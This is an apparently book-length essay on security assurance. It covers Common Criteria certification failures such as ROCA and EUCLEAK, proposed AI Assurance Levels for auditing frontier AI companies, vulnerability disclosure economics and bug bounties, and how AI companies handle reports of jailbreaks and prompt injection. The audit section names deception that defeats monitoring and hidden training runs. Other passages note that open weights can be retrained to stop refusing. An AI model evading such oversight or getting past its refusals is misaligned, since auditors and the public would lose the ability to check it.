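Microsoft's announcement, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, called the result "a measure of how secure" the two systems were. An assurance level doesn't measure that. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, thought the scheme's wording encouraged this mistake because its supporters worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult and so slightly exaggerated what each level achieved. The NSA, for instance, described its profile as suitable for a "moderate" level of risk.

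### Certified products that failed

Smartcards and payment terminals are a harder test for certification, because their makers expect criminals to get hold of them. In 2008 Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer and Anderson showed that card-payment terminals used in Britain did not adequately protect customers' card details and PINs. Visa had claimed that the terminals were evaluated under the Common Criteria (CC). GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw the British scheme, replied that it was not responsible for them because nobody had registered the evaluation with it or called the terminals "CC certified". *Assurance and Sustainability* criticises this response because it let suppliers go on describing a defective terminal as "CC evaluated".

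ROCA, a flaw that became public in 2017, affected products with genuine security certificates. It was in a software library that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library generated key pairs for RSA, a widely used encryption method, in a way that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one without physical access to the card containing the chip.

The library containing the ROCA flaw had spread through many certified products because the makers of cards and passports build on certified chips. Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom had helped discover the flaw, linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 others that referred to those 16. A reference doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable, but each of the 119 would need checking.

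Estonia's identity cards were among the affected products. An incident report sent to all EU members in June 2017 named two products and the company that assembled them, but not the maker of the chip. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. The government learned of the problem only at the start of September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

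Combining two certified components incorrectly can also make a product insecure. In the 2019 Minerva attack, researchers recovered private keys from a certified smartcard that used a certified cryptographic library. The library offered a secure version of its functions and a faster version without protection against certain physical attacks. The card's developers probably used the faster version by mistake.

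The longest-lived failure was EUCLEAK, which Roche (2024) found in another Infineon library. To sign a message, the chip performed a calculation on a secret random number, and the time some steps took depended on that number. Roche measured the timings with an electromagnetic probe held over the chip and used them to recover the signing key. He developed the method on a smartcard he could program himself, then used it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug in to prove their identity to websites. An attacker with the key can make a copy of the device that works for a given account.

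Roche estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had gone unnoticed through about 80 high-level evaluations. He lists 77 certifications and 27 smaller reviews for the affected chip families. Yubico switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners can't update the software on older keys. Infineon developed a fix without confirming or denying that all its chips were vulnerable.

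If each of 80 evaluations had independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been under 2 per cent. So either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw, or the evaluations repeated one another. They may have repeated one another because, according to Janovsky and colleagues, the same laboratory usually re-examines a product it has certified before. But Roche also knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the calculation, which some researchers had considered safe, so the laboratories may have been quite good at testing for known attacks and still been unlikely to find this flaw.

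### Who pays the laboratory

A laboratory that works for the vendor has a reason to please it. Anderson argued that ITSEC, by having vendors hire the laboratories themselves, encouraged them to shop around for the one that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. The authorities had foreseen this and could withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but under ITSEC they never did.

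Mutual recognition makes shopping around easier, because strict countries are supposed to accept certificates from lenient ones. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes certification as almost impossibly difficult in Germany, moderately difficult in the Netherlands, and easy in Spain and Hungary. An evaluation in Germany might cost three times as much as one in Hungary. Officials can't discuss these differences publicly without causing a diplomatic incident, so nobody fixes them.

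Most of this evidence comes from Anderson's own experience. He wrote in 2001 that the scheme had not worked satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen disputed cases he had been involved in. Disputes arise when something has gone wrong, so these cases don't show how often evaluations fail. But the conflict of interest doesn't depend on his cases, and Janovsky and colleagues describe it too.

Anderson and Moore write that some certification schemes are so poorly managed that approved products are less secure than products chosen at random. This could happen if the sellers of insecure products have the most to gain from a certificate and the examination doesn't stop them from getting one.

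Certificates may also protect the vendor to the customer's disadvantage. Suppose somebody forges a customer's digital signature on a document, and the customer is accused of signing it. A court might order the maker of the signing device to show its design to the customer's experts, but may see less need to if the device is certified. Anderson suspected that this was why makers of signature cards were so enthusiastic about the Common Criteria.

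Laboratories run by insurers are a partial alternative. American insurance companies, worried about fires from electric lighting, set up a joint laboratory in 1894, and it began approving security products in 1913. Insurers pay for much of the damage from fires and burglaries, so they want accurate tests. But these laboratories also get much of their income from testing fees.

### When the product or the attack changes

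A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. The Windows 2000 certificate covered the version with the third service pack and one further patch. When Microsoft released another security patch, customers could either install it and leave the certified configuration, or stay in that configuration with the vulnerability unpatched.

The Common Criteria let vendors make minor changes without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read the reports on 25 such updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified. According to several reports, a vulnerability lay outside the scope of the evaluation, but the reasons were in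 a document that the public couldn't see.

A certificate can also become misleading even if the product doesn't change. Anderson mentions bank vaults that laboratories certified to resist attack for ten minutes. A modern angle grinder can open them in much less time. Insurance laboratories in Germany and some other countries have withdrawn certificates as tools improved. American laboratories seem reluctant to do this, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

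A reform that began in 2015 was meant to address the misuse of profiles and levels. Companies, governments and academics would write one collaborative profile for each class of product, and the assurance levels would gradually disappear. Anderson thought vendors outside Europe had captured this process too. By 2020 Japanese companies were offering certified fax machines that worked like ordinary fax machines and did not encrypt faxes.

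The European Union has replaced its members' separate national schemes with a common one called EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025. The technical standard is still the Common Criteria, and the vendor still pays the laboratory, but EUCC's two assurance levels depend only on the grade of the vulnerability analysis. Grades 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 as "high", so the headline level now gives some information about the attacker. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years. Its holder has to watch for new vulnerabilities and assess their effects, and the scheme includes a procedure for certifying patches.

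### Whether certification makes products safer

Defenders of the Common Criteria reply that critics expect the wrong thing from a certificate. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) said that the Windows certificate showed a "securable" operating system, not a secure one. This describes the standard fairly, but it is a weaker defence of the market for certificates, since many buyers will pay extra only because they think the product is secure.

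The best evidence comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who used software to match 5,356 current and expired certificates with a public vulnerability database. They found 362 products with at least one known vulnerability, then measured whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They excluded smartcards from most of the analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

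Higher assurance levels were associated with less severe vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.28 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation with the number of vulnerabilities was only −0.02, which could easily be chance. The grade of the vulnerability analysis correlated slightly more strongly with both severity (−0.34) and number (−0.08).

Thorough evaluation may push vendors to remove their worst flaws. But products at high assurance levels may also be simpler, come from more careful companies or attract less attention from researchers. The study compared certified products with one another, so it doesn't show whether they are safer than uncertified products. It did find that they have much the same kinds of weakness as open-source software.

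About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. Some of this is unavoidable, because evaluators can't list flaws that nobody has found. The other 41 per cent were already public when the product received its certificate. The vendor may have patched them or placed them outside the scope of the evaluation, but readers often can't tell from the published documents.

Certification also produces published documents that can help limit the damage from a flaw. In 2019 researchers described TPM-Fail, an attack on certified security chips, and named one affected certificate. Janovsky and colleagues searched these documents and found six certificates for chips with vulnerable software.

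A certified product can be worth using even after it has been broken. Roche still advises people to use a vulnerable YubiKey rather than none. EUCLEAK requires an attacker to take the device, open it and use specialist equipment. The device still protects its owner against fake websites, which anyone can set up.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Independent auditors would use non-public information to check a company's safety and security claims. Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, indicating how confident the auditors are in their conclusions.

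| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; use of several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some internal documents | No evidence found that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, interviews with staff | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
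| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to a limit on computing power, even if it is trying to cheat | New methods of evasion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |

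Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that some recent assessments already reached AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible without new technology. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them both relevant experience and a professional interest in more audits.

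The proposal corrects some of the Common Criteria's faults. Its higher-level audits cover the whole company, which makes it harder to leave the riskiest part out of scope. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds a company's main product well controlled but misses a more dangerous model that staff use internally. They also warn that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, as happened with the smartcard in the Minerva attack.

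AI Assurance Levels (AALs) also treat the company as a possible adversary. They mostly reflect how hard it would have to work to deceive its auditors, whereas the Common Criteria grade the vulnerability analysis by the strength of the product's attacker. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and at AAL-4 they assume it may be hiding entire training runs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion.

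Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be invalid until the auditors had reviewed the change.

Brundage and colleagues also address the incentive problem. Under their proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties, avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue, and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around. Payment would not depend on the result, but an auditor might still worry about losing the next contract. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not choose one. Without an alternative, AI companies could end up paying their auditors much as vendors pay Common Criteria laboratories.

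People are likely to repeat another old mistake by assuming that a company with a higher assurance level is safer. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so an AAL-3 company is not necessarily safer than an AAL-1 company. Headlines that give only the level will encourage this mistake, as Microsoft's announcement did with EAL4.

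The scale also has no separate grade for the strength of the people attacking the model. Two companies could both pass at AAL-2, one after an hour of amateur attempts to bypass its safeguards and the other after a month of work by specialists. This difference would not be clear from the levels, though it would presumably be clear from the full reports. Adding something like the Common Criteria's five grades for misuse would make such results easier to compare.

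### Certifying a model that keeps changing

Suppose a company replaces its model every four weeks and an AAL-1 audit takes three weeks. Even if the audit starts on the day of release, its conclusion applies to the current model for only a week. Paying for 13 such audits a year would cost roughly $4 million to $8 million, which a leading AI company could afford. Time is the greater difficulty, especially for an AAL-2 audit that takes months.

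Software vendors avoid repeating a whole evaluation by showing that a change is minor. An evaluator can read the lines that changed and work out what else they might affect. A retrained model has no changed lines to read, so the evaluator has to test it again, subject to all the limits of red-teaming. Giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter can also make it riskier without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

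One proposal is to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors might examine how the company makes safety decisions once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. This would save time, but would make the latest model's certificate depend largely on automated tests, which are the easiest for a developer to train against.

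The lack of an agreed specification is harder to overcome. A protection profile for chatbots would have to define what counts as dangerous help with chemistry, for whom, and how much is acceptable. Without one, auditors can check a company against laws, industry practice and its own safety policy. A company that writes most of its own requirements is like a vendor who writes a security target without a profile, and it can make an audit easier to pass by promising less.

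Some claims still suit certification fairly well because they are about past events. Auditors can establish that a company ran the tests it said it ran, that the results were as reported, and that the right people approved a release. Each of these leaves a limited set of records to check, and the findings stay true after the next update, though they don't show that the tests were good enough. By contrast, the claim "we found no evidence that the model can help with novel cyberattacks" is only as strong as the search behind it, even if an auditor certifies it.

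## Disclosure, bounties and the price of a vulnerability

The EUCLEAK vulnerability went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations until an outside researcher found it. An outsider who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, and that choice affects how soon the maker fixes it and how many people exploit it before then. Many makers now pay for such reports, and the price can be evidence of how secure a product is.

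### Secrecy, publication and deadlines

In the past, people who found a flaw usually told the software's maker privately and waited for a fix. This keeps the flaw from attackers who don't already know about it, but it gives the maker little reason to hurry, because customers can't complain about a flaw they haven't heard of. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* mentions one flaw that Microsoft took more than two years to patch.

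In the 1990s, finders who were tired of waiting began to publish flaws on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them. This practice is called full disclosure. The finder gets public credit, embarrassment pushes the maker to work fast, and users can at least switch off the affected feature. But attackers get the same information on the same day and can use it until the patch arrives.

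Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC, an American centre that mediates between finders and makers, set a 45-day deadline, with extensions for flaws that were especially hard to repair. The finder still gets credit, and the maker has time to write a patch but can't put it off indefinitely.

Ozment reviews the early research on these policies. Arora and colleagues found that immediate publication made companies more likely to release a patch, and to release it sooner, but also increased attacks. In their mathematical model, the best deadline is shorter than the one the company would choose. Cavusoglu and colleagues concluded that no single deadline suits every flaw, because the right one depends on how hard the flaw is to fix, how dangerous it is and who uses the product. They also found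 that when several companies' products share a flaw, no policy can guarantee that every company will patch it.

Governments also look for flaws, and have a reason to keep them secret. An intelligence agency can use a flaw to break into an adversary's computers, but will eventually lose that ability if it tells the maker. While the agency keeps the flaw secret, its own country's citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

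### When telling the maker does harm

Most people in this debate assumed that finders should eventually tell the maker. Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004. A patch reveals the flaw to attackers, and many users are slow to install it, so disclosure leads to break-ins that might otherwise never have happened. Disclosure is worthwhile only if attackers would have found the flaw anyway, or if repairs leave them with noticeably fewer flaws to find.

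Suppose a well-meaning researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If she discloses it, attackers break into computers whose owners haven't installed the patch, at a total cost of C_pub. If she keeps quiet and no attacker finds it, the cost is zero. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of secret attacks, which costs C_priv, and then the flaw becomes public and costs C_pub as before. Let p be the probability that an attacker finds it. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

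p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only when p is above 50 per cent. The threshold rises to 80 per cent if secret attacks do a quarter as much damage. Faster patching lowers the threshold by reducing C_pub. If automatic updates cut the damage from public attacks to a tenth of that from secret ones, p only has to exceed 9 per cent.

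Even if attackers will certainly find the flaw one day, most people would rather suffer the damage later than now. Discounting future costs at 3 per cent a year, Rescorla calculated that disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would be at least 12 per cent more costly than discovery by a researcher. He doubted that the difference was that large, because secret attacks tend to leak within about a month and many computers stay unpatched long after that.

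The calculation leaves out the effect of disclosure on how carefully companies write software. Rescorla knew of this objection but set it aside because he had found no good data on it. He also limited his conclusion to new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, since research into a new kind can lead to better defences.

### Whether the stock of flaws shrinks

Rescorla tested whether searching for flaws was using up the supply. He took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database, worked out when each had entered its program, and looked at how many were found as they aged. He grouped them by year of introduction from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The most favourable reading gave vulnerabilities a half-life of about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no decline.

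The database often listed only recent versions of a program as vulnerable, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* avoided this error by tracing each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give priority to security. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 62 per cent were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the data estimated that they were reported once every 20 days at the beginning and once every 42 days at the end, and that searchers had found about two-thirds of all the flaws present at the start.

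In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They estimated that the number of remaining vulnerabilities was falling in both, although new code was not necessarily safer than old code.

Fewer reports may mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many hours people spent searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. The AI searches of 2026 found hundreds more flaws in Firefox, some of them many years old, so the earlier decline partly reflected the limits of the people and tools then searching.

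### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins to estimate rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. The bulletins credited finders for 182 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004, and he could confirm that at least two people had independently found 14 of them (7.7 per cent). The true figure was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every later finder, and he could not count anyone who found a flaw after its patch came out.

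He suggested several reasons why finders converge. They use similar tools and focus on the same small, security-critical parts of a program. When someone discovers a new type of mistake, others look for more examples of it. Finders may also turn to a new kind of target at about the same time. For instance, between August and October 2004, 22 vulnerabilities of various types became public in graphics libraries, the shared code that programs use to process images.

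In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found a higher rate, 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. An earlier version gave higher figures for Chrome, partly because it counted duplicate reports from Google's own automatic testing system and repeat reports from the same person.

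Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, examines 207 exploits from a private group that RAND treated as a stand-in for a government. RAND checked how many of the underlying vulnerabilities others had found and made public, and estimated that a vulnerability stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

| Study | What it compared | Period | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Separate reports to Microsoft | Until the patch, usually under three months | 7.7% |
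| Herr and colleagues | Separate reports of flaws in widely used software | No fixed period; for Chrome and Android, mostly within a month | 12.7% |
| RAND | A private collection and public knowledge | 90 days | 0.87% |
| RAND | The same | One year | 5.7% |
| RAND | The same | 14 years | 40% |

Much of the disagreement between estimates of the rediscovery rate comes from the length of time each one covers. RAND's own figures range from under 1 per cent to 40 per cent depending on the period, so a rate means little unless the period is given. The studies also looked at different flaws. People who report bugs to the same company at the same time often use the same methods, so they will find many of the same bugs. A group that collects exploits for a government has reason to prefer flaws that others will miss.

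RAND's yearly figure may also make secret vulnerabilities look safer than they are. It is the median over many one-year periods, so a few bad years hardly affect it. RAND estimated that a quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within about 18 months. An exploit seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put their average life at closer to one year.

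None of these studies measured how often two secret searchers find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about this kind of overlap. An adversary's agency that finds a flaw won't report it to Microsoft or publish it.

If we nevertheless use these rates as p in Rescorla's formula, a rate of 5.7 per cent justifies disclosure only if secret attacks do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones. At 12.7 per cent they have to do about seven times as much, and at 40 per cent only one and a half times as much. The case for telling the maker is therefore much stronger when an agency wants to keep a flaw secret for a decade than when it wants to do so for a month.

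### Sparse or dense

Schneier has asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability in a program that has ten removes a tenth of an attacker's opportunities, but if the program has 10,000, the attacker can simply use another.

The security researcher Dan Geer made a rough estimate in a 2019 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. He assumed that programmers write 100 billion new lines of code a year with four flaws per 100 lines, and that one flaw in 100 is a vulnerability. He also assumed that attackers turn one vulnerability in 200 into a working exploit, and that the public learns of half of those.

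10^11 × 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 100,000 known new exploits a year

The first three numbers imply 40 million new vulnerabilities a year, but the main public catalogue gained fewer than 15,000 in 2017. If those numbers are roughly right, vulnerabilities are dense and most never become public. All the numbers are uncertain, however. Data from the testing company Veracode suggested a quarter as many vulnerabilities per line, and figures for very severe vulnerabilities suggested that about 6 per cent had exploits, more than ten times Geer's rate.

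The answer also varies between products. Geer's assumptions imply 0.4 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about 60 times the density that Ozment and Schechter reported for OpenBSD. The OpenBSD figure includes only flaws people had found, so the true gap is smaller. Even so, finding and fixing flaws probably improves the security of a small, carefully maintained program more than that of a large one that is always growing.

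### What an unclaimed reward proves

Researchers may be able to estimate what the next flaw would cost to find even if nobody knows how many remain. Ozment and Schechter describe Schechter's earlier proposal for a market in undiscovered vulnerabilities, in which the price would approximate the cost of the labour to find one. A standing reward is a simpler version. Suppose a company offers $100,000 for a working exploit. Anyone who can produce one for $20,000 would make $80,000. If nobody claims the reward for a year, breaking the product probably costs more than $100,000.

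A company can't prove by testing that nobody can break its product, but it can offer evidence that breaking it would be expensive. The 1972 Air Force panel's figure of $8,000 for finding another flaw was an expert guess at that cost. A reward for finding flaws makes the estimate less dependent on experts, because anyone who thinks the company's figure is too high can make money by proving it.

The inference holds only if enough skilled people know about the reward, have time to try for it, and trust the company to pay them and not to sue. Most programmes reward only the first person to report a flaw, which weakens the inference further. If a hunter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody else will report the flaw first, a $100,000 reward is worth only $50,000 to her. An unclaimed reward then suggests only that an exploit costs more than $50,000, since an attacker doesn't have to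 be first.

The assumption most likely to fail is that nobody pays more than the software's maker. Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers will almost always outbid the maker, sometimes by a great deal. Even published market prices can understate what buyers pay. The RAND study quoted in blkstone's *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017) reports that one research firm charged three to five times the list prices of Zerodium, a company that buys exploits. If a broker offers $400,000, the maker's $100,000 bounty may go unclaimed even though the product is easy to break.

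A claimed reward therefore proves much more than an unclaimed one, which reflects the original asymmetry. The evidence from an unclaimed reward also goes out of date when finding exploits gets cheaper. If a new AI model cuts the cost of finding an exploit from $150,000 to $5,000, a product that seemed safe at $100,000 no longer is, even though its code hasn't changed.

### What companies get for their money

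Most bug bounties are much smaller than these examples and pay for individual flaws. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied the programmes for Chrome and Firefox in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013). Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 flaws and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190, or about $1,160 and $3,000 per flaw. These flaws made up 28 per cent of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost about as much as employing one security engineer, who would have been very unlikely to find as many flaws.

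Bounties are a cheap way to find flaws, but finding a flaw isn't always worth much. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) argues that the value of a report depends partly on whether attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it. A company gains little by paying for a flaw that nobody else would have found.

Bounties also attract people who report flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the free data-transfer program curl, ended its bounty in January 2026 and explained why in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Since 2019 the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. At one time over 15 per cent of reports were genuine, but in 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were, so the volunteers who run curl had to deal with at least 19 false reports for every real flaw.

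Stenberg blamed much of this on AI, which can describe an imaginary flaw convincingly in seconds. A person may then need hours to show that the flaw isn't there. Stenberg hoped that ending payments would remove the incentive to send such reports, and curl still accepts reports without paying for them. A working exploit would quickly prove that a flaw is real, but a project that required one would lose reports from people who can spot a flaw but can't exploit it.

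### Patches and rumours as instructions

AI has also increased the number of real flaws that people find. *Google's Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). Some of the increase may come from changes in counting, such as Mozilla's decision to list each bug separately.

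In the same eight months, Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Exploited vulnerabilities are still only a few in every thousand disclosed, though Google can't count attacks that nobody noticed. AI-found flaws may be more dangerous than average, because they are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's computer (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

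Google attributed the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly weaponising public flaws, rather than to large numbers of zero-days. It suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the old and new versions of a program than to search for an unknown flaw. In one example, an AI agent found a vulnerability in software from the company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week.

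Attackers may not need the patch to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. He could use his own AI agents to find an exploit before the public patch was available, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about. This threatens the embargo, the period in which open-source developers prepare a fix among themselves. They often work in public, so an unexplained code change or a remark in a chat channel may be enough of a clue.

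The usual disclosure deadlines are based on the assumption that rediscovery is slow. If the daily chance that an attacker finds a flaw is 0.1 per cent, the chance over CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is about 4 per cent. If AI raises the daily chance to 2 per cent, the 45-day chance rises to 60 per cent. Shorter deadlines would reduce this risk only if software makers can write patches faster and users install them.

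In Rescorla's formula, AI increases the harm from disclosure by helping attackers exploit unpatched computers, but it also raises p, the probability that attackers find the flaw without disclosure. As p approaches 1, secrecy only delays that discovery, and telling the maker becomes the better choice whenever secret attacks do more damage than the delay is worth. AI therefore strengthens the case for telling the maker and for giving it less time to respond.

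According to one of Schneier's readers, Madhavapeddy's proposals include preparing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and having network companies block attacks until users have updated. Small projects may struggle to do this because many lack access to the strongest models. In an earlier USENIX column, Geer thought that AI might find bugs faster than companies could fix them, and that governments might then make automatic updates compulsory, as some do with vaccinations for schoolchildren.

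### What AI companies accept as a flaw

A person who finds a flaw in an AI system may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 8 per cent had no channel and 48 per cent mentioned AI flaws.

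The policies that did mention AI accepted flaws that resemble ordinary security problems more often than other kinds. The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user has no right to | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that take over a model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
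| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round a model's refusals (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| Confident false statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies gave several reasons for excluding flaws. Some regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model or saw no security impact, and Meta's policy excluded results that researchers couldn't consistently reproduce. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks might be impossible. Google's first argument makes sense if the aim is to protect users from each other, but it fails when the person at risk is outside the conversation, such as the target of a weapon the model helped design.

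A company may exclude a problem from its bounty and still address it in another way. Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and at least one vendor runs a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many forbidden requests. Such a bounty could put a price on misuse if the company defined success clearly enough that hunters trusted it to pay. It would provide much less evidence about a model that looks for weaknesses on its own, because the hunters are people, whose knowledge and access differ from the model's.

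*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for AI companies to accept a much wider range of reports. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. Piao and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI already offer legal protection, compared with 18 per cent of other policies.

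A shared disclosure system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. If a finder tells only one company, the rest stay exposed, and publishing the jailbreak after that company fixes it would give attackers a method to try on all of them. Cavusoglu and colleagues' result about shared software flaws suggests that even a good system won't get every company to respond.

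### Whether a model can be patched

Shevlane and Dafoe warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) against assuming that software's disclosure norms would suit AI research. They argued that publication can help either attackers or defenders more, depending on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway and can use it, and whether defenders can find a solution and spread it widely. In software, defenders often can, because the maker can write a patch and send it to users. The harm from a misused AI system may have no such remedy. For example, a software update can't protect readers from persuasive lies that people have already written with a model.

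Since then, AI has made software a less favourable case. Attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit before many users install it, so releasing a fix also helps attackers. Some AI developers have responded by giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it let Mozilla use an early version of its model on Firefox. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the developer holds back a tool for finding flaws.

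Fixes are easier to distribute for a model that runs only on its developer's servers than for most software. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the change at once. Attackers can't compare the old and new versions line by line to learn what changed, though they can still probe the new one. If the fix works, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret.

A lasting fix is harder to make. A filter may stop the reported prompt but let through a translation of it, and the adaptive attacks described earlier beat most of the published defences they were tested against. A developer should therefore test a fix against new variations before the finder publishes, and keep the old attacks to try on later models. A deadline can force a developer to respond, but if the attack method has no known remedy, the developer may only add a narrow filter that looks like a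 fix.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can't recall the copies. It can release an improved version, but anyone can keep the old one or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A patch can still help when the flaw harms the person who has to install it. A business whose open-weight assistant obeys instructions hidden in e-mails will want the update, but someone who uses the same model to plan a crime benefits from its failure to refuse and won't install a fix.

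For that second kind of flaw, a disclosure deadline pressures a developer that can no longer do much. Publication may still help people who can block the misuse by other means, and can inform decisions about releasing the next model. But the best time to pay outsiders to look for such flaws is before the weights are public, while the developer can still act on what they find.

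## Proving that no hole exists

Tests, certificates and bounties all depend on somebody finding the flaw, whereas a proof can rule out a whole kind of flaw before anyone finds an example. The 1972 Air Force panel wanted a small, provable core, but nobody finished such a proof for a complete general-purpose operating system kernel until 2009. AI systems now write proofs about widely used software in weeks.

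### One proof for every input

Suppose a program stores incoming characters in a row of 100 memory slots, numbered 0 to 99, and uses a counter, n, to track how many are full. When a character arrives and n is below 100, the program writes the character to slot n and adds 1 to n. If n is 100, it discards the character. Another part of the program removes a character and subtracts 1 from n, unless n is already 0. The security rule is that the program must never write outside the row, because an attacker could use such a write to change other data.

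Arrivals and removals can come in any order, so there are 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible sequences of 1,000 steps. A proof covers them all, and all longer sequences, with the invariant "n is between 0 and 100":

- It is true at the start, when n is 0.
- Every step preserves it. An arrival raises n only if n is below 100, and a removal lowers n only if n is above 0.
- It rules out a violation. The program writes only when n is below 100, and the invariant guarantees that n isn't negative, so it always writes to a slot between 0 and 99.

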